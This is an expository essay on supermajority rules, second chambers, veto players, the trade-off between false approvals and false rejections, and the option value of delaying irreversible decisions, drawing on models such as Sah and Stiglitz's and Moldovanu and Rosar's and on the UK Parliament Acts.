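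Neutrality is not always desirable, however. Criminal courts deliberately favor acquittal because most people think convicting the innocent is worse than freeing the guilty. Rappaport, who defends supermajority rules, similarly argues in Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* that a departure from neutrality needs a justification, but that there are many good ones. For example, constitutional provisions should be of higher quality than ordinary laws because they last longer and are harder to repeal, and special interests may push for too much spending. Rappaport compares supermajority rules to the rules people set to make it harder to have another helping when they know they overeat.

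This argument answers May's theorem as an objection to all supermajority rules, but it does not justify any particular one. The Senate's general 60-vote rule applies to bills that cut spending as well as bills that raise it, so a tendency to overspend cannot explain it. The comparison with overeating also favors the rule too much, because dieters follow a rule they made themselves, while the Senate's rule binds later majorities that had no say in adopting it, although they could abolish it.

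### Waiting for a better proposal

A committee that turns down one proposal may later receive a better one. In *On the Optimal Majority Rule*, Compte and Jehiel (2010) model a committee that considers random proposals one at a time until enough members accept one. Each proposal has a value that is the same for everyone, plus a personal gain or loss that differs between members and averages zero. Members vote for a proposal if it is worth at least as much to them as waiting for a better one. Waiting does not give them more information about the current proposal.

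In a large committee of patient members, the best share of votes to require equals the probability that a member gets more than the average benefit from a proposal. If personal gains and losses are symmetrical, that probability is one half, and simple majority is best. In one of Compte and Jehiel's examples, the part of a proposal's value that all members share lies anywhere between −1 and 3, and each member's personal gain or loss between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely. Members can expect a payoff of about 3 under simple majority, 2.5 if three-quarters must agree and 2 under unanimity. The committee passes an excellent proposal in each case, but under the stricter rules the long wait uses up part of the benefit. Requiring only a quarter of the votes also yields about 2.5, but there the loss arises because members accept mediocre proposals for fear that others will soon pass something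 worse.

The best share can differ from one half. If a typical proposal leaves 70 percent of members slightly above the average and 30 percent far below it, the best requirement is 70 percent. Strict rules therefore make sense where decisions tend to give many people small benefits and a few people heavy losses, which is a more precise reason for them than a general fear of change.

Compte and Jehiel show that unanimity is best, however, if members can negotiate over how to divide the benefits. Under majority rule, a proposal needs to satisfy only some members, so the committee will accept a smaller total gain and leave the others with nothing. Under unanimity, it holds out until the gain is large enough to satisfy everyone. Buchanan and Tullock expected bargaining to make unanimity unworkable, but they assumed that people hide what they would accept, while in this model everyone can work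 it out. The model seems closer to a dispute over how to share a budget than to one over whether to allow abortion, where no payment is likely to persuade the losing side to agree. Even without such negotiation, unanimity can be best in a small committee whose members are extremely patient, because they hardly mind delay.

### Two chambers instead of a larger majority

A second chamber is another way to require more agreement. In their chapter *The Bicameral Legislature*, Buchanan and Tullock agree with Madison that the two chambers should represent people in different ways, because otherwise the second is not worth the extra time and effort it takes to reach decisions. They illustrate this with 39,601 voters arranged in a square of 199 rows and 199 columns. Each row elects one member of the first chamber, and each column elects one member of the second.

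In a single chamber with 199 districts of 199 voters each, a coalition can win with 100 voters in each of 100 districts. That is 10,000 people, or about a quarter of the electorate. Groups that each care strongly about one measure can form such a coalition by trading votes. With two chambers, they would typically need about 17,500 people, or 44 percent, to win in both. A single chamber would need a seven-eighths majority rule to give the same protection.

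A seven-eighths rule would also obstruct measures that most people want. A second chamber obstructs them much less, because when people's feelings on an issue are about equally strong, as they might be on foreign policy or the criminal code, a majority of the public will usually have a majority in both chambers. The strongest argument for a second chamber is that it mainly hinders groups that trade votes to pass favors for themselves.

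Real chambers offer less protection, because their districts overlap more. Each US state contains whole House districts, so some coalitions can win in both chambers with little extra support. Buchanan and Tullock thought American farmers already had such a coalition. They regarded the president as a kind of third chamber, elected by the whole country and able to veto deals that benefit a few places at everyone's expense. Trump gave much the same reason for vetoing H.R. 131, though a president can also use the veto to reward or punish particular places.

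The political scientist William Riker defended second chambers on different grounds in *The Justification of Bicameralism* (1992). Sometimes no option can beat every other in a majority vote. Suppose three legislators must decide what to do with a budget surplus. The first prefers roads, then schools, then a tax cut. The second prefers schools, then a tax cut, then roads. The third prefers a tax cut, then roads, then schools. Roads beat schools by two votes to one, schools beat the tax cut, and the tax cut beats roads. Because the preferences form a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

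Riker argued that a second chamber delays such arbitrary decisions, because a majority that happens to win in one chamber may not win in the other. When opinions fall along a single line, as they often do on spending, there is no cycle, and the option preferred by the middle voter beats every other. If the middle members of the two chambers want roughly the same thing, they can agree on it quickly. A supermajority rule in one chamber would delay both arbitrary decisions and those where the majority's choice is clear.

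This advantage shrinks if the chambers' middle members want different things, as those of the House and the Senate easily can. Delay also does not make the outcome of a cycle any less arbitrary. If the status quo is one of the options in the cycle, a majority would prefer some other option to it too, so keeping it reflects what the majority wants no better than choosing another option in the cycle would. Delay does make policy change less often, which was Madison's reason for wanting a senate.

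## Does a second approval prevent more mistakes than it causes?

Buchanan, Tullock and Rae mostly asked how people who want different things should decide together. But people who want the same thing can still disagree about a proposal, because nobody knows for certain how it will turn out. A second approval can prevent false approvals, but it can also add false rejections. Whether it helps overall depends on how often reviewers make each mistake and how much harm each does.

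### What a second reviewer adds

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compared organizations whose members review proposals and tell one another only yes or no. Suppose that a share *a* of proposals is good, that each good one brings a gain *G* and that each bad one causes a loss *L*. A reviewer passes a good proposal with probability *p* and a bad one with a lower probability *r*, and reviewers make their mistakes independently. With one approval, the average value of a proposal is

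*aGp* − (1 − *a*)*Lr*.

If two reviewers must both approve, a good proposal passes with probability *p*² and a bad one with probability *r*², so the average value is

*aGp*² − (1 − *a*)*Lr*².

Subtracting one from the other shows that the second approval pays if

(1 − *a*)*Lr*(1 − *r*) > *aGp*(1 − *p*).

Both sides concern proposals that the first reviewer would pass and the second would stop. The left side is the loss the bad ones would cause, and the right side is the gain the good ones would bring.

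Suppose half of 100 proposals are good, each good one brings a gain of 1, and each reviewer passes 80 percent of the good proposals and 30 percent of the bad ones. The first reviewer passes 40 good proposals and 15 bad ones. On average, the second then stops 8 of those good proposals and 10.5 of the bad ones.

| Approvals required | Good proposals adopted | Bad proposals adopted | Average value if a bad one costs 1 | Average value if a bad one costs 5 |
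|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 15 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| Two | 32 | 4.5 | 0.275 | 0.095 |
| Three | 25.6 | 1.35 | 0.243 | 0.189 |
| Four | 20.5 | 0.4 | 0.201 | 0.185 |

If a bad proposal does as much harm as a good one does good, two approvals are best, though only slightly better than one. If it does five times as much harm, a single approval is worse than rejecting everything, and three are best. Each extra reviewer does less good because earlier reviewers have already rejected most of the bad proposals. Good proposals make up 73 percent of those that reach the second reviewer and 95 percent of those that reach the fourth. A fourth approval would be worthwhile only if a bad proposal did more than 5.4 times as much harm as a good one did good, and a fifth only if it did more than 14 times as much.

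Sah and Stiglitz explain their condition by asking what to do when two reviewers disagree. In this example, the reviewers disagree about 16 good proposals and 21 bad ones. If every mistake does equal harm, it is better to reject all 37, as requiring both approvals does. On the same assumption, letting either reviewer approve becomes better once more than 57 percent of all proposals are good, because most of the disputed proposals are then good. Hamilton's defense of the veto therefore depended on his low opinion of the laws that legislatures pass.

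The effect of a second approval also depends on whether reviewers tend to pass too much or reject too much. Suppose they pass 70 percent of good proposals and 20 percent of bad ones. One such reviewer is worth 0.25, the same as before, but requiring a second approval lowers the value to 0.225, because these reviewers already reject too much and a second veto makes that worse. It helps in the table because the reviewers there pass too much.

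### More reviewers without more vetoes

A reviewer can add information without having a veto. In the example where a bad proposal causes a loss of 1, a panel of three that decides by majority yields 0.34, more than any number of reviewers who each have a veto. If the loss is 5, a panel of five that needs four votes yields 0.29, compared with 0.189 for the best number of reviewers with vetoes. Both panels do better because one reviewer's mistaken refusal can't block a good proposal.

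In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz found that a panel should require more votes when the proposals it receives are worse. A simple majority is best if reviewers are as likely to approve a bad proposal as to reject a good one, and if proposals are worth nothing on average. Their reasoning supports requiring more than a majority when approving a bad proposal would do more harm than rejecting a good one, but it gives much less support to letting any one member block a proposal.

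A chain of vetoes requires fewer reviews than a panel, since later reviewers see only what earlier ones passed. With 100 proposals, three reviewers in a chain carry out about 192 reviews, while a panel of five carries out 500. But even in a chain, if a bad proposal loses as much as a good one gains, a second approval is not worthwhile when each review uses up more than about 4.5 percent of a good proposal's value. Sah and Stiglitz also note that a chain takes longer than a panel whose members work simultaneously, and that a project may lose value if competitors act first. They do not consider that waiting can also bring new information.

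Another remedy for false rejections is to let a sponsor try elsewhere. Suppose there are two pairs of reviewers, both members of a pair must approve, and a proposal that one pair rejects can go to the other. Good proposals then pass 87 percent of the time, up from 80 percent with a single reviewer, and bad ones pass 17 percent of the time, down from 30 percent. Sah and Stiglitz loosely compare this arrangement to a market economy, where a project that one firm turns down may find another firm to back it. With enough layers of this kind, even poor reviewers could sort proposals almost perfectly if reviewing cost nothing. A country has only one national legislature, so the sponsor of a blocked bill usually has to wait and try the same bodies again.

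### When reviewers make the same mistakes

If the second reviewer always reaches the same verdict as the first, the second approval changes no decisions, and the value is 0.25 minus the cost of the extra review. Partial copying removes part of the benefit. If a bad proposal does 5 units of harm and the second reviewer copies more than 21 percent of the first one's verdicts, judging the rest independently, requiring two approvals is worse than rejecting everything.

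A second approval can do harm if reviewers wrongly approve the same proposals but make their false rejections independently. A misleading forecast might make the same bad proposals look good to everyone, while each reviewer has different mistaken reasons for turning down good ones. The second reviewer would then stop none of the bad proposals that the first had passed, but would still stop a fifth of the good ones. With equal stakes, the value would fall from 0.25 to 0.17. If reviewers shared their false rejections and made their false approvals independently, the second approval would raise the value to 0.355.

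Madison's advice that the two chambers of Congress should differ also applies to the information they use. Two chambers that rely on the same experts or follow the same party will often miss the same problems, even if voters elected them in different ways. Debate lets reviewers share what they know, but it can also spread one reviewer's error to the other.

Reviewers may also take less care when they know that someone else will check. Christensen, Knudsen and Warglien tested this in a laboratory in *Role ambiguity and endogenous adaptation*. Participants accepted or rejected pictures of a red circle, whose size and position determined whether accepting it would earn or lose a point. They worked in pairs, and in some pairs both people had to accept a picture, while in others one acceptance was enough. People made less effort when they clearly understood how to exploit the arrangement. Those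 who always held the same position in the sequence changed their behavior, but those whose positions switched at random did not.

This is a problem for fixed procedures such as a bill's path through Congress, where everyone knows who comes next. A House member can vote for a popular but badly written bill and count on the Senate to stop it. Later stages can also make earlier reviewers too strict, so a proposal may fail at the first stage. Christensen and colleagues cite a field study by Reitzig and Maciejovsky, who found that middle managers passed fewer ideas upward in steeper hierarchies.

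### A test on mutual funds

These predictions are hard to test because organizations seldom track how the proposals they rejected would have turned out. Investment funds are an exception, since the price of a stock is public whether or not a fund buys it. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, studied more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds. Csaszar classified the funds by how many managers had to agree, based on the research firm Morningstar's descriptions of how each fund's managers made decisions.

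Csaszar then used later returns to judge each fund's decisions to buy or pass over the stocks available to it. Buying a poor stock was a false approval, and passing over a good one was a false rejection. Because the funds chose from different sets of stocks, Csaszar used repeated random sampling to make their error rates comparable. Funds that required more agreement bought fewer stocks, made fewer false approvals and made more false rejections, as Sah and Stiglitz had predicted. Csaszar considered this a demanding test because stock returns are so random that one would hardly expect how managers vote to make any difference.

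The results support the basic trade-off, but a strict rule is worth having only if the false approvals it prevents would do more harm than the false rejections it adds. Funds choose their own rules, so those that require more agreement may differ in other ways, for instance by hiring more cautious managers. Fund managers all want higher returns and can soon see whether they got them, whereas legislators may disagree for decades about whether a law was a mistake.

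### When the veto player wants to look competent

Politicians care about their reputations as well as results. *Optimal Checks and Balances Under Policy Uncertainty* (Gratton and Morelli, 2021) models a proposer and a veto player who each want voters to think them competent. Each is competent with probability *c*. A competent proposer's reform brings a benefit *A*, and an incompetent proposer's reform does damage *D*. Incompetent proposers always propose something, because proposing nothing would reveal their incompetence. Competent veto players can tell good reforms from bad and block only the bad. Incompetent veto players can't tell, so they choose whatever seems likely to make them look better.

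Passing a reform is risky for an incompetent veto player. If it turns out badly and voters find out before the next election, they will know the veto player was incompetent. Blocking it is safer in that nobody will ever learn whether it would have worked. But voters also know that incompetent politicians block good reforms, so blocking everything looks bad too. In equilibrium, incompetent veto players pass some reforms and block others at random, and they block more when voters are more likely to find out in time how a reform turned out. Better-informed voters, who would normally improve government, can therefore cause more good reforms to be rejected.

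Gratton and Morelli conclude that the veto is worth having whenever *c* ≤ *D*/*A*, where *c* is the share of competent politicians, *D* is the damage from a bad reform and *A* is the benefit of a good one. UNSW, Gratton's university, lists a 2023 erratum to the article, but this condition follows directly from the payoffs. Suppose incompetent veto players block everything. No bad reform then gets through, which saves (1 − *c*)*D* compared with having no veto. Good reforms fail only when the veto player is incompetent, which loses *c*(1 − *c*)*A*. The saving is at least as large as the loss if *D* ≥ *cA*, which is the same condition. When it holds, the veto is also worthwhile if incompetent veto players let some reforms through.

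If a bad reform harms voters at least as much as a good one helps them, the condition always holds. Otherwise the answer can depend on how soon voters learn the results. The table gives the average value of a reform to voters when 60 percent of politicians are competent and a good reform is worth 100.

| Damage from a bad reform | No veto | Veto, if voters almost never learn the results in time | Veto, if voters almost always do |
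|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 41 | 39 |
| 35 | 46 | 47 | 43 |
| 10 | 56 | 49 | 44 |

In the middle row, the veto helps slightly if voters learn the results too late and hurts if they learn them in time. Gratton and Morelli therefore suggest stronger checks on complex policies with distant effects than on policies whose results soon become clear. When nearly all politicians are competent, there are few bad reforms to stop. The veto still becomes worthwhile again, even if a bad reform does little damage, because an incompetent veto player can assume that most reforms are good and will seldom block one.

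The bottom row shows why some emergencies favor fewer checks. In an epidemic or a financial crash, doing nothing may do far more harm than an imperfect response. *D*/*A* is then small, and the veto mostly blocks useful action. But a mistaken military response to a suspected attack could be worse than doing nothing, in which case the condition favors keeping the veto.

Giving the veto to someone who does not face election can keep reputation from distorting its use. Gratton and Morelli find that if the veto player cares only about voters' welfare and judges the costs as voters do, the veto always helps. But an unelected veto player who greatly overestimates the damage from bad reforms will block every reform whose quality they cannot judge. The veto then helps only if *c* is below *D*/*A*, and voters have no easy way to remove that person.

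Voters have the most reason to want a veto when they rarely learn how reforms turn out. But incompetent politicians writing a constitution then prefer a system without one to protect their reputations, since a veto player might expose their incompetence.

### How proposers respond

Tsebelis's result that another veto player can never make more changes possible assumes a fixed set of proposals, and so does the claim that an extra veto never adds false approvals. But people may write different proposals when they know they will have to get them past a veto.

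In *Veto Players and Policy Entrepreneurship* (2015), the political scientists Hirsch and Shotts show how requiring a second approval can improve policy. In their model, each policy has a position on a line from left to right and a level of quality, meaning things everyone values, such as lower costs or honest administration. Only the proposer can develop quality, which takes resources. Everyone's payoff is the policy's quality minus the square of the policy's distance from their own ideal point, and the proposer's payoff is also reduced by the resources used to develop quality.

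Suppose a centrist decision-maker's ideal point is 0, the proposer's is −2, and each unit of quality costs the proposer 2. Without a veto player, the status quo is 0, since the decision-maker would already have moved policy there. The proposer's best offer is a policy at −1 with a quality of 1. The decision-maker accepts it but gains nothing, because the added quality exactly offsets the move to the left.

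Suppose there is also a veto player with an ideal point of 1, who has kept the status quo at 1. To win this player's consent, the proposer offers a policy at −0.5 with a quality of 2.25. The proposal is more moderate and of higher quality, and the decision-maker's payoff is 2 instead of 0. The veto player helps the decision-maker only if the proposer is good at developing quality and badly wants change. If each unit of quality takes 8 units of effort, the proposer moves policy only from 1 to about 0.6, and the decision-maker would be better off without the veto player.

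The model also allows for two rival proposers on opposite sides, and Hirsch and Shotts (2025) concentrate on that case in *Veto Players and Policy Development*. If the veto players are moderate, both sides develop proposals but put less work into them than they would without vetoes. As the veto players become more extreme, the side that likes the status quo stops making proposals, while the other side may work harder to satisfy its opponents. A veto can help centrists most in this situation, even though only one side seems to be doing constructive work. If the veto players become more extreme still, both sides stop making proposals and the status quo remains.

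Hirsch and Shotts use this to explain the history of the US Senate. In the 1970s both parties developed legislation, later the majority developed most of it while the minority obstructed, and today there is often gridlock. Over this period, the senators whose votes decide whether a filibuster succeeds moved apart faster than the typical members of the two parties. The model fits this history, but so would any theory in which polarization causes gridlock. It also assumes that proposers and veto players agree on part of what makes a policy good. They may agree that a green energy subsidy should go to well-run companies, but a veto player who opposes all such subsidies may prefer a badly designed bill that is easier to defeat.

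A veto can also make proposers careless. Law & Liberty's *How Separation-of-Power Systems Can Disrupt, Rather than Preserve, the Status Quo* compares courts that strike down laws to car insurance. Insured drivers drive more miles and take less care because they don't bear the full cost of an accident. Legislators who expect a court or a president to stop their worst bills may likewise pass more bills and draft them less carefully. If they pass enough additional bills, more laws could take effect than without a veto.

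In the earlier example, one reviewer passes 55 of 100 proposals and two pass about 37, so sponsors would have to submit about 150 proposals instead of 100 for the same number to become law. A smaller increase can still do damage if the extra proposals are bad. If each bad proposal that passes does 1 unit of harm, the second approval stops being worthwhile when the number of bad proposals rises from 50 to 78 and the number of good ones stays the same.

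A second chamber can also write bills, so it adds proposals as well as a veto. Law & Liberty's *Testing the Logic of Veto Points* compares how many laws four US states passed before and after they changed the number of chambers in their legislatures. Georgia, Pennsylvania and Vermont passed more laws on average after they added a second chamber, although the increase in Georgia was too small to rule out chance. Nebraska passed more after it abolished one in the 1930s. The article calls these figures illustrative at best. Because the number of laws rose whether a state added or abolished a chamber, the increases may have had little to do with the number of chambers.

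## When is it worth waiting before an irreversible decision?

Extra approvals take time, which Sah and Stiglitz counted only as a drawback. But people may learn something while they wait, and what they learn is most useful before an irreversible step. Option value is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. It gives defenders of veto points a precise argument for delay, which holds only if waiting keeps the choice open.

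### Clearing a forest

Two 1974 articles worked out the idea independently. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop land if development would destroy something irreplaceable.

Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming in the first of two periods, clear it in the second, or keep it. A cleared forest never grows back. Farmland is worth 30 in the first period and 100 in the second. The forest is worth 10 in the first period. In the second, it is worth 180 if scientists find something valuable in it and 20 if they do not. The two outcomes are equally likely.

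| Plan | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear now | 30 | 100 | 130 |
| Keep forever | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Wait, then choose | 10 | 140 | 150 |

A government that compares only the first two plans will clear the forest. Waiting is better than either, because the government can then keep a valuable forest and clear a poor one. Waiting yields 150 if the government learns which kind of forest it has. If it learns nothing, it gets 110 whatever it does next, so the option value is 150 − 110 = 40. Waiting also gives up 20 in the first period, so the net gain is 20. The comparison doesn't assume that the government fears risk, because the table uses only averages.

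*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) shows that for a single decision-maker the option value can be zero but never negative. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will take too many irreversible steps. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, Fisher included, used averages this way.

The gain from waiting depends on how much people learn. If the scientists' verdict is right only three-quarters of the time, waiting is worth 130, no more than clearing the forest at once. If they learn nothing, waiting is worth 110. Anyone who defends a delay should therefore be able to say what information it will bring and how reliable that information will be.

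There is little evidence on the size of option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Option value was larger in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. The compensation they implicitly wanted for deciding now instead of a year later was more than 75 percent of what they would pay on average for the improvement. However, the survey was small, and its respondents weren't spending real money.

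### Voting on a step that nobody can reverse

The United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union in 2016 by simple majority. That decision was hard to reverse, whereas a vote to remain would have allowed another referendum later. Moldovanu and Rosar (2021), in *Brexit*, ask whether two options that differ in this way should need the same number of votes. They point out that Montenegro required 55 percent for independence in 2006, while Quebec in 1995 and Scotland in 2014 required only a simple majority.

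In their model, voters choose each period whether to remain or leave, and voting ends once they leave. Remaining gives everyone ½ per period. Leaving gives 1 to each person who benefits from it in that period and 0 to everyone else. The share who benefit, *p*, and the people who make up that share both change at random from period to period. A payoff in the next period is worth *δ* times the same payoff now.

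If voters could later rejoin, it would be best to leave whenever *p* exceeded ½. When leaving is permanent, remaining has an additional option value, *Δ*, which solves

*Δ* = *δ* E[max(0, *Δ* + ½ − *p*)].

Here E means the average over all possible values of *p* in the next period. The expression inside is how much better it would then be to remain than to have left already, or zero if leaving would be the right choice by then. A planner who wants the highest average payoff should leave only if *p* is at least *p*\* = ½ + *Δ*.

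Suppose *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. It falls below *p*\* with probability *p*\*, and when it does, the average gap is *p*\*/2. The equation becomes *Δ* = *δp*\*²/2, and substituting *p*\* − ½ for *Δ* gives

*p*\* = (1 − √(1 − *δ*))/*δ*.

A permanent step should have more support the more the future matters. The planner's threshold is about 59 percent if *δ* is 0.5, 76 percent if it is 0.9 and 91 percent if it is 0.99.

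Voters won't apply this threshold on their own. With *δ* at 0.9, the option value is 0.26, but a person who benefits from leaving gains 0.5 immediately and so votes to leave. Requiring 76 percent of the votes corrects for this. The exact figure isn't critical in this case, since a two-thirds rule keeps 96 percent of the option value, but a simple majority or a 90 percent rule loses about a fifth of it.

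Sometimes it is best never to leave. Suppose that on average only 40 percent of people benefit from leaving, and *δ* is 0.9. Even in a period when everyone would benefit, leaving gains 0.5 per person immediately but loses an average of 0.1 in every later period, a total loss of 0.9 in present value. In general, if the average share who benefit, *m*, is below one half, the planner should never leave if *δ* is at least 1/(2(1 − *m*)), which is 0.83 in this example.

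Voters can still end up leaving under simple majority rule. Those who benefit from leaving today would rather remain forever, because they may lose from having left tomorrow. But if they expect the others to vote to leave soon anyway, remaining only postpones the loss, so they might as well take today's gain. When enough people think this way, the vote to leave passes, as they expected. The expectation that nobody will vote to leave is equally self-fulfilling. A strict supermajority rule prevents the bad outcome because people can no longer believe that an exit is coming soon. In one of Moldovanu and Rosar's examples, 43 percent of voters benefit from leaving on average, and if *δ* is 0.9, requiring 79 percent of the votes is enough to prevent that outcome.

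In the same example, the bad outcome under simple majority makes each person lose an average of 0.37 if *δ* is 0.9 and about 6.8 if it is 0.99. The loss grows without limit as *δ* approaches 1. Too strict a rule does less damage. When leaving is usually beneficial and the future matters a great deal, the loss stays below 1, because people who lose from leaving today start to vote for it once they see how long they would otherwise have to wait.

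That last result relies on today's losers expecting to gain later. Farmers or exporters who knew that leaving would always hurt them would never vote for it, and a strict rule could then block it permanently. Moldovanu and Rosar note that if nobody's interests ever change, simple majority is best, since there is nothing to wait for. If interests change only slowly, the case for a supermajority gets stronger, because people who gain today are even more eager to leave. The model is therefore better suited to decisions whose effects on each person are hard to foresee than to long-standing conflicts of interest.

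### Ending the argument by a clear margin

Shortly before the 2016 referendum, UK Independence Party leader Nigel Farage, who campaigned to leave the EU, said that a 52–48 vote to remain would be "unfinished business by a long way", but he accepted that a two-thirds vote to remain would settle the matter. Moldovanu and Rosar turn this into a voting rule in which either side wins permanently if it reaches a set margin. Otherwise, the country remains for now and votes again.

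This removes the self-fulfilling rush to leave if voters care enough about the future. In the example where 43 percent benefit on average, it does so for any *δ* above 0.92, whatever the margin. Voters know that in some later period most people will oppose leaving and can then settle the question for good. Remaining today no longer seems merely to postpone leaving, so even those who would gain from leaving vote to remain.

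The rule is less helpful when leaving is sometimes right. The threshold for leaving must still be *p*\*. The good outcome requires just the right number of people who oppose leaving to vote for it, so that remaining does not win by too much and become permanent. Real voters could hardly coordinate like that. A country must also be able to commit itself to remaining, which is difficult where each parliament can undo what the last one did.

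Chan and Suen (2012), in *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?*, also study a group in which each option needs enough votes to win. Members watch evidence arrive and can vote for either option or keep waiting. Under simple majority, one extremely impatient member can make the whole group decide almost at once. That member will accept either option on very little evidence. Others therefore rush to pass the option they favor before the evidence shifts toward the other option and the impatient member helps to pass it.

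A supermajority rule prevents this, because a few impatient members can no longer complete a winning coalition. One extremely patient member cannot hold up the group forever either, unless the rule requires unanimity. But a supermajority rule tends to make groups deliberate for too long. Chan and Suen find that most members prefer simple majority if members differ only in patience or only in which option they favor, so the case for a supermajority rule depends on members differing in both.

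### When the chance to wait does harm

A single decision-maker can ignore an option to wait, but a voter cannot stop other voters from using it. *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) models a group that votes on a permanent project and, if the group rejects it, votes on it again one period later. In each period, each person has an even chance of receiving a benefit of 1 from the project, and everyone pays a cost *c*. People know whether they will benefit now, but not whether they will benefit later.

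Suppose *c* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the first vote is final, simple majority is the best rule. If the group can vote again, the best rule requires between 7/11 (about 64 percent) and two-thirds of the votes, and simple majority becomes the worst rule, worse even than unanimity. One reason is that the best projects pass in the first period, so those that come up again are worse than average and need stricter scrutiny.

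Yet the second vote can also make people choose badly in the first. One example is a very large electorate voting by simple majority on a poor project with a cost of 0.8. If the vote is final, everyone rejects the project, since even those who benefit now would gain 0.2 today and expect to lose 0.3 later. If there will be another vote, the project has an even chance of passing then, so waiting carries an expected loss of 0.15. People who benefit now prefer to adopt it immediately, at an expected loss of 0.1, because if they wait, they may have to pay for it in a period when they get nothing from it.

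Good projects have the opposite problem. If a project costs 0.2, everyone supports it in a final vote, because even those who lose today expect to come out 0.1 ahead. If they can vote again, today's losers oppose it and hope to get it next time, because waiting is worth 0.15 to them.

Averaged over all projects, each person in this electorate can expect about 0.19 from a single final vote, but only 0.10 if there is a second vote under simple majority. A two-thirds rule brings the figure back to 0.19 because it makes it almost impossible for a disputed project to pass at either vote. The rule therefore helps by taking away the option to wait. Messner and Polborn find that in finite groups of more than five people, even the best rule leaves members worse off on average than one final simple-majority vote.

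Messner and Polborn find that in groups of at least 31, the best supermajority requirement stays between 64 and 75 percent even when there is a 50 percent chance that the group can later cancel a project without cost. This is because cancelling needs a supermajority too, much as a repeal has to get past the same veto points as the original law.

### Reforms that people would later welcome

Waiting can also preserve a bad status quo. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) gives an example in which a trade reform would help the industries where 40 percent of people work and hurt the industries where the other 60 percent work. A third of the people in the hurt industries would gain by moving to better jobs after the reform, but nobody knows in advance which third. Every winner gains 0.2 and every loser loses 0.2.

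The reform would benefit 60 percent of the population. But each person in the threatened industries has a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-in-three chance of losing 0.2, an expected loss of 0.067. They all vote against the reform, and it fails by 60 percent to 40. If they had known who would gain, it would have passed by the same margin.

Uncertainty can also lead a majority to adopt a reform that turns out to hurt most people, but voters then see the results and can repeal it. When they reject a good reform, they learn nothing about who would have gained, so they will reject it again. Under simple majority rule, mistakes that favor the status quo therefore tend to last longer.

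Fernandez and Rodrik use this to explain trade reforms in South Korea and Taiwan in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments imposed the reforms against the wishes of business, which later became their strongest defender. These cases fit the theory, but all of the reforms lasted, so they do not show how often governments with fewer checks impose reforms that businesses were right to oppose. A comment on the article, also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004), adds that uncertainty can help a reform survive. Once people have moved into the activities it rewards, they vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known their own prospects from the start.

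Moldovanu and Rosar explain why their result is the opposite of Fernandez and Rodrik's. In the trade example, people can reverse the reform and can learn about it only by trying it. In the Brexit model, leaving is permanent and people learn while they remain. Many real decisions lie in between. Messner and Polborn note that voters can also learn from other places that have adopted a policy. If a neighboring country's reform had shown which workers gain, a delay would have helped the trade reform pass.

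### When inaction is irreversible too

Keeping the status quo is sometimes harder to reverse than changing it. The OECD notes that warming continues while governments wait for better climate science, and that some of the damage is permanent. People sometimes argue for waiting because governments cannot recover the money they spend on acting early. But a government can relax emission limits if the danger turns out to be smaller than it feared, while it cannot bring back an ecosystem that has collapsed. A veto that blocks emission limits in that situation keeps the government on the irreversible course.

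A government also cannot recover the money it spends on cutting emissions, so irreversibility alone does not settle whether to wait. The government has to compare that loss with the lasting damage from emissions, and consider how much it would learn from each year of delay. The same comparison applies to AI, where a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, but a delay may also do lasting harm.

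Delay has no option value if the missing knowledge will never arrive. It may still give tempers time to cool, as Madison hoped when he defended the Senate, but that is a claim about people's judgment and needs separate evidence.

### Delay or denial?

A veto meant to give people time to learn need not be permanent. A suspensive veto postpones a decision for a fixed period, after which the other side can go ahead. In the forest example, a suspensive veto lasting one period raises the expected result from 130 to 150, while a permanent veto held by someone who always wants to keep the forest lowers it to 110. If the scientists need longer than one period, the suspensive veto also lowers the expected result to 110, because the government clears the forest later without knowing any more than before.

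Britain's Parliament Act 1911 replaced the House of Lords' veto over most bills with a power to delay them for up to two years, which a further act cut to one year in 1949, according to the UK Parliament. The Institute for Government traces the 1911 act to the conflict that followed when the Lords, the unelected second chamber, blocked the government's budget in 1909. Bills that only raise or spend money can become law a month after they reach the Lords, even if the Lords have not passed them.

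The House of Commons can overrule the Lords on other bills only by passing essentially the same bill in two successive sessions. The Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024) explains that this takes at least 13 months. The government can accept some of the Lords' changes in the second session or send the Lords a list of compromises, so the delay can improve the bill.

The Commons has used this procedure only seven times since 1911. Three other times, ministers brought a bill back and the Lords agreed to it. These figures do not measure how much the delaying power matters. The Lords often give way in the first session because they know they would eventually lose, and ministers may make concessions to avoid losing a year. The Hansard Society says nobody can reliably estimate how often the threat of being overruled has changed the Lords' behavior.

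A recent British bill shows how delay can change a result without anyone being overruled. In 2025 the Commons passed a bill to legalize assisted dying for terminally ill adults, but it ran out of time in the Lords after a group of peers proposed hundreds of amendments, as Macdonald (2026) recounts in *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament*. The Labour MP Lauren Edwards reintroduced the bill, and in September 2026 the Commons rejected it by 286 votes to 270, according to LifeNews' *British Parliament Defeats Bill to Legalize Assisted Suicide* (2026).

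Elected members looked at the question again and reached a different answer, which could count as a success for delay, but we cannot tell from the vote whether they had learned something about the bill or responded to pressure. Passing the bill and delaying it were also both partly irreversible. Parliament could have repealed the law but not undone the deaths that took place under it, and a later vote could not help people who wanted to use the law but died during the delay. In *Assisted dying's journey through Parliament comes to a halt*, Mullock (2026) expects the debate to continue.

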